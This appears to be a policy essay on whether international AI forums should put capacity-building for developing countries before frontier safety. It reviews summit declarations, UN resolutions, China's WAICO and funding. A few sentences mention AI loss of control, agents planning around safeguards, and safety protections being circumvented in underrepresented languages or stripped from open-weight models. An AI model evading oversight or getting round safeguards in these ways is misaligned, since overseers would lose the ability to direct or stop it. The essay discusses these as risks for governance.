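# Should International AI Forums Put Capacity-Building for Developing Countries Before Frontier Safety?

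## How international AI forums decide what comes first

Since late 2023, governments have discussed artificial intelligence (AI) mainly in two international settings. One is a series of summits, each run by its host country, in Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The other is the United Nations, whose General Assembly has adopted several resolutions on AI and created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue. Governments disagree about what these meetings are for. China, India and many developing countries want them to spread skills, computing power and access. The United Kingdom, at least at first, and scientists such as the Canadian Yoshua Bengio have wanted them to reduce the dangers of the most capable models.

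Capacity-building means helping a country gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use, build and govern AI. Its supporters hope to narrow the AI divide, the gap in these abilities between and within countries. Diplomats usually call developing countries as a group the Global South, though their interests differ widely. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) describes them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. Frontier safety is work to prevent severe harm from such models, chiefly catastrophic misuse (such as help with making a biological weapon) and loss of human control.

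Governments can prioritise capacity-building or frontier safety by giving it more of the programme and stronger wording in the text they sign, by funding it, or by setting up an institution with a mandate to keep working on it after the summit. Stronger wording is the easiest of these to secure, and most complaints that a summit "dropped" safety or "ignored" development concern wording alone. A budget or a standing body is harder to secure and to undo, so it is better evidence of what governments want.

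### Who holds the pen

At a summit, the host controls the agenda. It names the event, picks the theme, decides whom to invite, circulates a draft and then collects signatures. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the purpose of the first meeting as finding next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", and every country that accepted the invitation agreed to that subject. A government that dislikes the final text can decline to sign without stopping the others. Hosts therefore have to choose between a strongly worded text and a long list of signatories. India chose to seek more signatories, and held back its declaration for a day in February 2026 to gather them, according to an Agence France-Presse report in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

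In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, notes that any UN member can propose a resolution at any time, and that the United States did so first on AI, followed by China. Getting a resolution agreed is harder, since a sponsor, or a pair of ambassadors serving as facilitators, must write a draft and then seek agreement from the whole membership. The General Assembly can decide by vote, but these resolutions are not binding, and much of their influence comes from having every state's support.

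Resolution 79/325, which created the scientific panel and the dialogue, took seven months to negotiate, with Spain and Costa Rica as facilitators. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, consultations with member states opened on 17 January 2025. A paper listing possible elements followed on 28 February and a "zero draft" on 19 March. Delegations had reached their fifth reading of that draft by 12 May and were on a fourth revision by mid-July. The Assembly adopted the text on 26 August. A process this long gives any delegation that objects to a strong phrase many chances to get it softened. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, says that including everyone gives the UN process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

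Summit declarations do not bind anyone either, but a new summit host can start from scratch, while a UN facilitator has to build on what member states have already agreed.

### Four summits, four texts

| Summit | On severe risk | On access and capacity | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, by misuse or loss of control | One passage welcoming policies that could help developing countries | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, China and India; New Zealand joined in 2024 |
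| Seoul, May 2024 | A plan to set thresholds for "severe" risk, with chemical and biological weapons and evasion of human oversight as examples | A section on inclusivity: AI education, joint research and talent development with developing countries | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | A short paragraph on trust and safety, noting earlier voluntary commitments | First of six priorities, with a new platform for public-interest AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; not the US or UK |
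| New Delhi, February 2026 | A sentence on "potential security aspects" and industry-led voluntary measures | Most of the text: affordable access, skills, shared research and examples of use | 88 countries and organisations at first, 91 later, including the US, UK, China and Russia |

Summit statements emphasized frontier safety most strongly at Seoul. In the ministers' statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), governments committed to work with companies and researchers on thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. The signatories included India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so the commitment extended beyond Western countries. Chinese officials attended the ministerial meetings but did not sign the statement, according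 to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

Nine months later, the version of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) contained no thresholds. France had written a different draft that did not include the Seoul plan, so nobody had to repudiate the plan.

France had several reasons to move the agenda away from safety. It called its meeting the AI Action Summit and shared the chair with India. The preparatory group on governance included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations, and worked for seven months. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described its approach as "a broad lens", running from technical standards to ethics guidelines. A group with that membership was unlikely to produce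 a text about catastrophic risk. France also had an industrial interest, since it had a national AI champion in Mistral. The Paris priorities combined wider access with open models, less market concentration and "industrial recovery". In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reports some policymakers' view that Paris began a shift from governance to commerce. The French text made room for two different aims, inclusion and commerce, at the expense of safety.

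The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration. Washington warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while a British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. A year later both governments endorsed New Delhi's declaration, which is weaker on both of the points Britain had raised, so those objections are unlikely to have been Britain's only reasons for declining.

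The two texts make the American change easier to explain. In Paris, the participants had recommitted themselves to the UN's planned scientific panel and dialogue. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, mentions neither body, nor the UN itself. It does not use the words "risk" or "safety", and for security it relies on voluntary measures and policies that "enable innovation". An administration opposed to regulation had little left to refuse. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, drew that conclusion in the Khaleej Times report, calling the agenda "AI-industry approved". The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more favourable. He thought it mattered that there were any commitments at all, and wanted governments to build binding ones on them.

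The long list of signatures is therefore poor evidence that the world has agreed to put capacity-building first. Developing countries got most of the wording in New Delhi but little else. The phrase "developing countries" is missing from the text, and governments mostly "take note of" the declaration's charters and platforms, which is how diplomats avoid either approving or disapproving. The large sums around the summit were commercial. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of AI and deep-tech investment over two years, all of it in India. The first 88 endorsers were 86 countries, the European Union and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91. That total includes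 89 countries, so the common phrase "91 countries" is slightly too high.

The summits look different on institutions. Leaders at the Seoul summit backed AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and proposed a network among them. The hosts of the next two summits did not repeat this language, but they had no power to close other countries' institutes.

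### From an American resolution to an American "no"

The UN track began on 21 March 2024, when the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Biden administration resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. Its title included both sides' priorities, safety and development. China's resolution on capacity-building, 78/311, followed in July.

The next step was the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the Assembly adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. Secretary-General António Guterres had set up an advisory body of experts in 2023, and IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* traces the idea of a scientific panel and a global dialogue to that body's recommendations. Sweden and Zambia then led the talks among member states. The member states kept the panel and the dialogue but not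 the global fund for AI that the experts had also recommended. On funding, the Compact only asks the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing.

Resolution 79/325 turned the Compact's two promises into working bodies, and its terms are worth knowing in some detail, since both sides now quote them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) establishes:

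- an Independent International Scientific Panel of 40 experts, serving for three years in a personal capacity, who summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts once a year and may not prescribe policy;
- a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year and has seven themes, among them "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open-source software.

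The Dialogue's stated purpose is to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to close digital divides. Safety is one theme within that development mandate. The resolution does not mention catastrophic harm, and it excludes military AI from both bodies' work. The mandate puts capacity-building first, but the resolution gives it no such priority in funding. Neither body has its own budget, and the UN Secretariat must support both "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary contributions.

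Neither camp thought it had won outright. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records the debate on adoption. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, and warned the others not to mistake the bloc's flexibility for surrender on "robust capacity-building". Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence.

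The United States chose to let the resolution pass without a vote. At the same meeting, it demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it. Six months later, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members, the American delegate did ask for a vote. The Assembly approved the appointments 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (Ukraine because of a Russian nominee). The delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). China urged the Panel at that meeting to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

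A week later, in New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". This is fairly consistent with the American endorsement of India's declaration. The Trump administration will sign statements about access and adoption, which suit American exporters, but it will not accept a standing international body with a say over the technology. Kratsios was in New Delhi partly to offer other countries American technology as the base of their "sovereign" AI. The administration's position obstructs any forum with a strong mandate, whether for safety or for capacity-building.

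By late 2026 the Trump administration had softened its tone on AI risk but not its position on governance. In September, the Associated Press reported that Trump was still calling fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax"; by early November, according to Reuters, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails". Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In September, at a UN Security Council meeting on frontier risk that France had called during its presidency, Kratsios warned against any "drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes that exchange and a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Washington now seems willing to discuss AI's dangers with one rival at a time. China does not oppose international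 oversight so long as it sits within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

### The first Global Dialogue

Because there was no new money, UN bodies that already had staff ran the Dialogue. Four of them form a joint secretariat, and two of those coordinated the first session: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture. Neither works mainly on testing models for dangerous capabilities, and each approached AI from its existing work. ITU has long worked on connecting people, and at the opening its head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, spoke about the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The Dialogue met alongside ITU's annual AI for Good summit. UNESCO has a 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, and its director-general spoke about protecting languages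 and cultures.

The secretariat's influence is limited, because the resolution fixes the themes and the two Co-Chairs, in 2026 the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, choose the topics and write the summary. But the secretariat shapes the programme and the guest list, and a different pair of agencies would probably have shaped them differently. The Co-Chairs grouped the seven themes into four clusters, in this order: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safety together with compatible rules, and human rights together with oversight. Aneja and Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab object to that order in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They think it assumes that more access to AI is always good, which leaves no room to ask who profits or whether AI helps development at all. So not all critics of the capacity-first view are worried about rogue superintelligence.

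Before the session, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) turned this finding into a discussion question for officials and experts about how global bodies should weigh the two.

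The "ranking" should be read with some caution because it is presumably a count of ticks. The submission from CCG (2026), a research centre in Delhi, reproduces the question, which asked each respondent to select up to four of the seven themes. Respondents could tick both safety and capacity-building without having to choose between them. The safety option read "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which covers biased hiring software and unreliable medical tools as well as models that escape human control, so a tick for it doesn't show support for frontier safety specifically.

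The respondents were also self-selected. Organisations with time, English and an existing interest in AI policy are the most likely to answer a UN call, so the totals are not a reliable measure of public opinion in any country. They can show how the views of people who speak for states differ from those of people who choose to write in. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half of the written contributions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the most, so the preference for safety is unlikely to be only a Northern one. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), for example, calls for the Dialogue to agree on "AI red lines", uses too dangerous to human rights and democracy to allow. The submissions do not settle which aim should come first, but they do weaken the case for treating what governments of the Global South ask for as what everyone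 there wants.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants in all. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and growth; Aneja and Gupta count that as absence, and it was certainly a low level of attendance. The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report, which warned that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The Co-Chairs' summary, which appeared in September, lists four areas of emerging convergence, as the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out:

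- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them needs sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

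Capacity-building features in the first two entries. Severe risk from frontier models has no entry of its own, although safety had a full cluster on the programme and most non-governmental groups had ranked it first. A group of 163 delegations tends to converge on points that none of them opposes, and very few governments object to investing in skills or protecting children.

The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as Co-Chairs. Their task is harder because resolution 79/325 requires them to negotiate "common understandings on priority areas" among governments. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, where the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel members' terms run until February 2029, but Tanner and colleagues point out that the Dialogue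 has a mandate for only this one further session.

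## How capacity-building works, who wants it and what it has delivered

### What the General Assembly asked for in 2024

The fullest statement of the capacity-building agenda is UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). China sponsored it, more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, a little over three months after the American-led resolution on safe AI. In it, member states resolve to bridge AI divides "between and within countries". They encourage developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to offer training, joint laboratories, research partnerships and technology transfers. Including developing countries among the donors lets China give aid while still counting itself as one of them.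 Poorer governments are to include AI in their development plans, and UN agencies are to help them draft strategies.

The sixth paragraph has attracted the most political interest. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI systems throughout their life cycle. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese diplomats can quote the paragraph as a criticism of those controls. American diplomats could still accept it because it does not oblige any government to sell. It covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, and elsewhere the Assembly asks for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" and for respect for intellectual property.

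The resolution specifies no funding, sets no deadline for any government and creates no new institution. Its only task with a deadline fell to the Secretary-General, who had to report, "within existing resources", to the Assembly's session after next on the obstacles that developing countries face. The resolution calls for wider access to infrastructure but does not mention chips or computing power, which are the hardest inputs for a poor country to get. It does not cover military AI. It discusses risk in general terms, without mentioning loss of control over AI or AI help with weapons of mass destruction.

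### China builds an organisation

China followed the resolution with its own initiatives. In September 2024 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented an AI capacity-building action plan at the UN and promised ten training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025. That December, China and Zambia set up a "group of friends" on AI capacity-building in New York. Such groups are informal caucuses where diplomats coordinate their positions, and they have no formal powers.

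The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a more serious undertaking because it rests on a treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and a 38th had joined by mid-August. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the first 37: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The list includes Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Vietnam, but not India or any G7 member.

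Support for capacity-building in the Global South is very wide, but support for doing it through a Chinese-led body is a good deal narrower. More than 140 governments put their names to a resolution that required nothing of them, while 38 signed the treaty. Ratifying it takes more commitment than signing. China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November 2026, nearly four months after the signing ceremony, and 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the Xinhua news agency, quote the foreign ministry as saying that China was the first member to do so.

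According to the lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026), who went through the agreement article by article, WAICO has a Council of all members and a Secretariat. Its functions include capacity-building, aligning members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, encouraging open-source software, and running a platform to match supply and demand among members. Like the UN bodies, it may deal only with civilian AI. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, so if WAICO had 38 members, 18 votes could carry a decision at a meeting of 26. The treaty takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin work with a tiny membership.

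None of this obliges China to hand over chips or models, or lets WAICO overrule another country's export controls. WAICO's stated purposes include an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, wording close to that of the 2024 resolution. The commentary *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts WAICO's approach with American export controls, which Beijing describes as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony.

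At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or about eight per country if divided evenly among the 130 or so members of the Group of 77. Eight well-chosen officials could make a difference to a small regulator, but they are too few to staff a health service or a national computing centre.

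### What India, Africa and Brazil want

India makes much the same case for inclusion as China. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. India used its own summit a year later to put access at the centre of the New Delhi Declaration. But it also wants to be a supplier. In March 2024 its government approved a programme of roughly $1.25 billion, part of which subsidises the use of AI chips by Indian researchers and start-ups. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. India hopes to speak for the Global South itself and has a border dispute with China, so it has little reason to do so through an organisation in Shanghai.

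India's objection seems to be to Chinese leadership, since India takes part in UN capacity-building alongside China. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* describes a network of capacity-building centres that Saudi Arabia and Kenya promoted early on. Fourteen countries have nominated institutions for the network, including Brazil, China, India, Kenya, Rwanda and South Africa.

African governments put more weight on ownership. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its ministers endorsed in July 2024, calls for AI designed for African needs in farming, health and education and built with African data, languages and skills. It also treats bias and dependence on foreign systems as dangers in their own right. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) mentions an African "AI factory" initiative that develops models in African languages and prices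 its services in local currencies. Local pricing matters because a university that earns shillings or naira but rents computing power in dollars pays more when its currency falls. Thirteen of the Union's 55 members were among WAICO's first 37 signatories, so most have not chosen China as their main channel for capacity-building. Two of the thirteen, Kenya and South Africa, also support controls on frontier models.

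Brazil has joined WAICO, but its priorities differ from China's on payment for the data and creative work that AI companies use. When Brazil chaired the BRICS group of emerging economies in 2025, the leaders' statement on AI repeated the usual demands for access and a central role for the UN, and also called for fair payment for this material. Brazil's Senate had passed a bill along those lines in December 2024. Brazil also provides capacity-building on a modest scale. Its national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House.

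China cannot simply rely on BRICS to advance its capacity-building agenda. Of the group's ten full members in 2025, seven had signed the WAICO agreement by the end of July 2026, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not. The G20 has been even less reliable. During its 2025 presidency, South Africa set up a task force on AI, data governance and sustainable development and promoted an AI initiative for Africa. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit that November and took over the presidency for 2026. An agenda that depends on a rotating chair can lose its sponsor within a year, as AI safety did between the Seoul and Paris summits.

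### The case for urgency

The argument for putting capacity first starts from harm that is already happening. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, mostly in poor countries, many of which have X-ray machines but too few people trained to read the images. Software can now read them, and since 2021 the World Health Organization has accepted it as an alternative to a human reader when screening people aged 15 and over. Each year that a district goes without the software, people die who would have lived with it. Supporters of capacity-building argue that preventing these deaths should come before preventing a catastrophe that may never happen.

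The concentration of computing power makes the delay worse. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the Scientific Panel's preliminary report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. That leaves about 10% for everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. The Panel says the AI divide also comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops. Poorer countries risk being unable to "build, inspect, or audit" the systems they rely on (The Next Web, 2026).

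A government that cannot inspect an AI system also has trouble arguing about the rules for it. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which first proposed the Panel and the Dialogue, found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the non-UN international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. The same problem arises less visibly with technical standards, which participants at a diplomatic meeting in February 2026 called a "hidden power" in AI governance, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). Engineers write these standards in committees over several years, and a ministry with two AI specialists cannot spare one to attend.

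This last part of the argument is the most persuasive, because it holds even if AI's economic benefits prove smaller than its supporters expect. It has weakened slightly since 2024, because with 163 delegations in Geneva, exclusion from the talks is no longer the main complaint. Tanner and colleagues report that some experts saw the Dialogue as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. But delegates still need staff at home who can advise them on what to ask for.

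The tuberculosis example also shows a weakness in the case for putting capacity-building first. The software is cheap and has existed for years, and health ministries and development banks could distribute it now without a global AI forum. The urgent need is a strong reason for somebody to pay for capacity-building, but a weaker reason for an AI forum to put it ahead of problems that no other body handles.

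### From money to use

Capacity-building is a series of steps that depend on one another. Money buys or rents computing power. Engineers use it, along with data in the right language and from the right population, to train a model or, far more cheaply, to adapt an existing one. Skilled people then fit the system to a task, and an institution such as a hospital, school or farm advisory service has to buy it, check it, maintain it and change its own routines to use it. A failure at any step can waste the earlier work. For example, an AI system that finds more suspected tuberculosis cases on X-rays achieves little in a district without laboratories to confirm the cases or drugs to treat them.

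Donors tend to prefer the early links because they can count them. A minister can open a data centre or announce a number of trainees, but a cleaned-up set of crop records or a procurement office that can refuse a bad contract is harder to publicise. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made a related point when the UN released the Panel's preliminary report, saying, "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist." If Gill is right, access alone could widen gaps between and within developing countries, since the capital city's best hospital will use a new model long before a rural clinic does.

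The Scientific Panel covered the whole chain in a November 2026 brief on capacity-building. It concluded that developing frontier models is only one route to AI capacity. Countries can also use existing systems, adapt openly available ones or build small systems for particular tasks, which have already produced documented benefits in health and agriculture. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) also reports the panel's finding that governments can adapt language models at modest cost by using open models, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. It adds that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value of any part of the chain but currently attract the least investment.

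The experts were equally firm that access is not enough. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages than in English, and that users can get around their safety protections more easily in some of them. The remedy the experts describe is tests written with native speakers, so that a government can see how a system performs for its own population before buying it. They also warn that counts of computing power, models and trainees are only a partial measure of capacity. Most of the promises that governments make at summits are counts of this kind, including China's 5,000 places.

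The brief implies that a poor country can start a useful AI programme without a billion-dollar data centre. But the evidence is weighted toward older tools. Researchers have had years to study AI tools that read X-rays, while the general-purpose agents that can now finish a day's software work are too new for comparable studies in low-income countries. The Panel calls the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models "uncertain". If those gains turn out to be large, countries that settled for narrow tools will have missed them, and the gap in computing power will matter more than the brief suggests.

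### Who pays

The agenda is weakest on funding. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI tried to balance access against risk in its final report, *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024), published in English as *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its members relied mainly on shared science and regular discussion to address risk. They considered an international AI agency with stronger powers but decided against recommending one yet. They proposed to widen access through a network of training centres and a global fund that would take contributions in cash and in kind, including computing time, data and models. They described their agreement as broad rather than unanimous, and no member had to endorse every point.

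After member states left the fund out of the Global Digital Compact, Guterres proposed a voluntary version of it in 2025, a global fund for AI capacity open to contributions from governments, companies and foundations. In New Delhi in February 2026 he set its target at $3 billion. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 had proposed a $60 billion fund for their continent, 20 times the UN's target for the whole developing world. Both figures are targets, and no one is obliged to contribute to either fund.

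WAICO has firmer plans for its funding. According to Magliveras, the Council will set annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and may take members' level of development into account. WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals and earn revenue from joint projects. But it can collect dues only from members, and states must ratify before they become members. In November 2026 China's foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation up and running.

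American money serves a different purpose. Tanner and colleagues describe a Pax Silica fund that is expected to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each for a system that speeds shipments of chips and minerals through customs, starting with Panama's ports. This may help Panama, but the fund's purpose is to secure supply chains. The governments that could give the most are paying for programmes they control and leaving others to contribute voluntarily to the shared fund. A recipient country can get a course in Shanghai or a customs platform from Washington more easily than a grant to clean up its own health records, even though the grant is closer to what the Scientific Panel thinks it needs.

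### Chinese influence and rival suppliers

Critics of the capacity-first agenda often say that it serves China. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that Beijing has moved on from building infrastructure and promoting the standards that go with it to a broader effort to recast the norms and institutions of AI governance. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China is courting the Global South to help set international rules. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, says Serbia's membership of WAICO should be a "wake-up call" for Europe, because she thinks the organisation exists to normalise an alternative to rights-based governance.

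China has a commercial interest in helping other countries build AI capacity. Officials who train on Chinese systems will know how to buy and regulate them. A country that adopts Chinese technical standards will find Chinese products easier to connect, and WAICO's platform for matching supply and demand gives Chinese firms an obvious place to sell. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the idea that China wants to impose its values through such help "a far-fetched fantasy", but he does not address the commercial interest there. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, Xue adds that China would welcome the United States as a partner in the work.

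The help can still be valuable despite that interest. American companies also hope to gain customers from their government's AI diplomacy. A recipient with two suppliers can compare prices, ask for better terms and reject a bad offer. Kazakhstan has gone furthest in testing this. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement in July, and its president praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference.

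The bargain works only while countries can deal with both sides, and Washington may try to stop them. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, reports that American officials were drafting a letter in August to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. Dependence on one supplier can also narrow the choice, though more slowly. Once a tax office has built its records around one company's model and its staff know no other, a rival's lower price may not cover the cost of switching. Recipients keep their bargaining power for longer if they own their data and employ people who can test a system before the government adopts it, but neither supplier has much reason to pay for that.

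## How frontier-safety cooperation works, who wants it and what it has delivered

### The case for acting together

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. Supporters of frontier safety start from this fact, which also troubles supporters of capacity-building. On 23 September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel and won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, told a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council why it should worry every other government. He named three threats, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026): catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation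 in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

The argument that Bengio and like-minded scientists make from these threats has four steps:

1. A few companies in a few countries create the risk, so most governments cannot reduce it at its source.
2. The harm crosses borders. An engineered virus, or an AI agent that breaks into computer networks, can reach countries that had no part in building the model.
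3. Competition weakens restraint. A company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a rival, and a government that makes its companies wait may fear helping a rival state.
4. No company or country can therefore rely on its own caution, and the leading ones have to agree on limits together.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help to fill in the details. This fits the point about competition, since companies that would slow down only if their rivals did would behave this way. But so would companies that simply like to be seen favouring caution, so the statements are weak evidence.

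The argument is less convincing as a case for a worldwide forum. If a handful of companies create the risk, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of it without the other 191 members of the UN. One objection is Bengio's worry about concentrated power, since two governments that policed the frontier together would also control it. The number of actors who create the risk may also grow, because once a developer releases a capable open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can run it and strip out its safeguards. Both objections are reasonable, but they are a better case for consulting all countries than for requiring their consent.

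People also disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. The Scientific Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

### Five tools and who enforces them

Cooperation began with a shared scientific assessment, because governments that cannot agree on what is dangerous will not agree on limits. After Bletchley, Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. About 100 experts contributed, including nominees of 30 governments. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm, but does not recommend policies. In a text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, governments promised to use the report to guide and align their policies "where appropriate", which leaves each of them free to ignore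 it.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does similar work with a broader mandate. The General Assembly appointed its members over American opposition. They come from every region and cover AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and the panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, reflects that breadth. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) highlights the experts' judgement that AI is "neither inherently good nor bad" but needs better safeguards.

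The Panel's authority depends on its reputation for independence, which is now in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose systems it assesses. Such ties do not show that any of the Panel's findings are wrong, but they give governments that already suspect the safety agenda of serving American companies a reason to discount those findings.

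Common tests are the next step, because British and Kenyan officials can compare results only if they agree on what to measure (for example, how much a model helps a beginner to make a pathogen), how to run the test and what counts as a pass. Government testers from nine countries, including Kenya, and the European Commission held their first joint meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, according to *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The testers mostly depend on companies to give them access to models. The Panel also doubts that safeguards designed today will work once AI agents can understand and plan around them, a technical problem that no treaty would solve.

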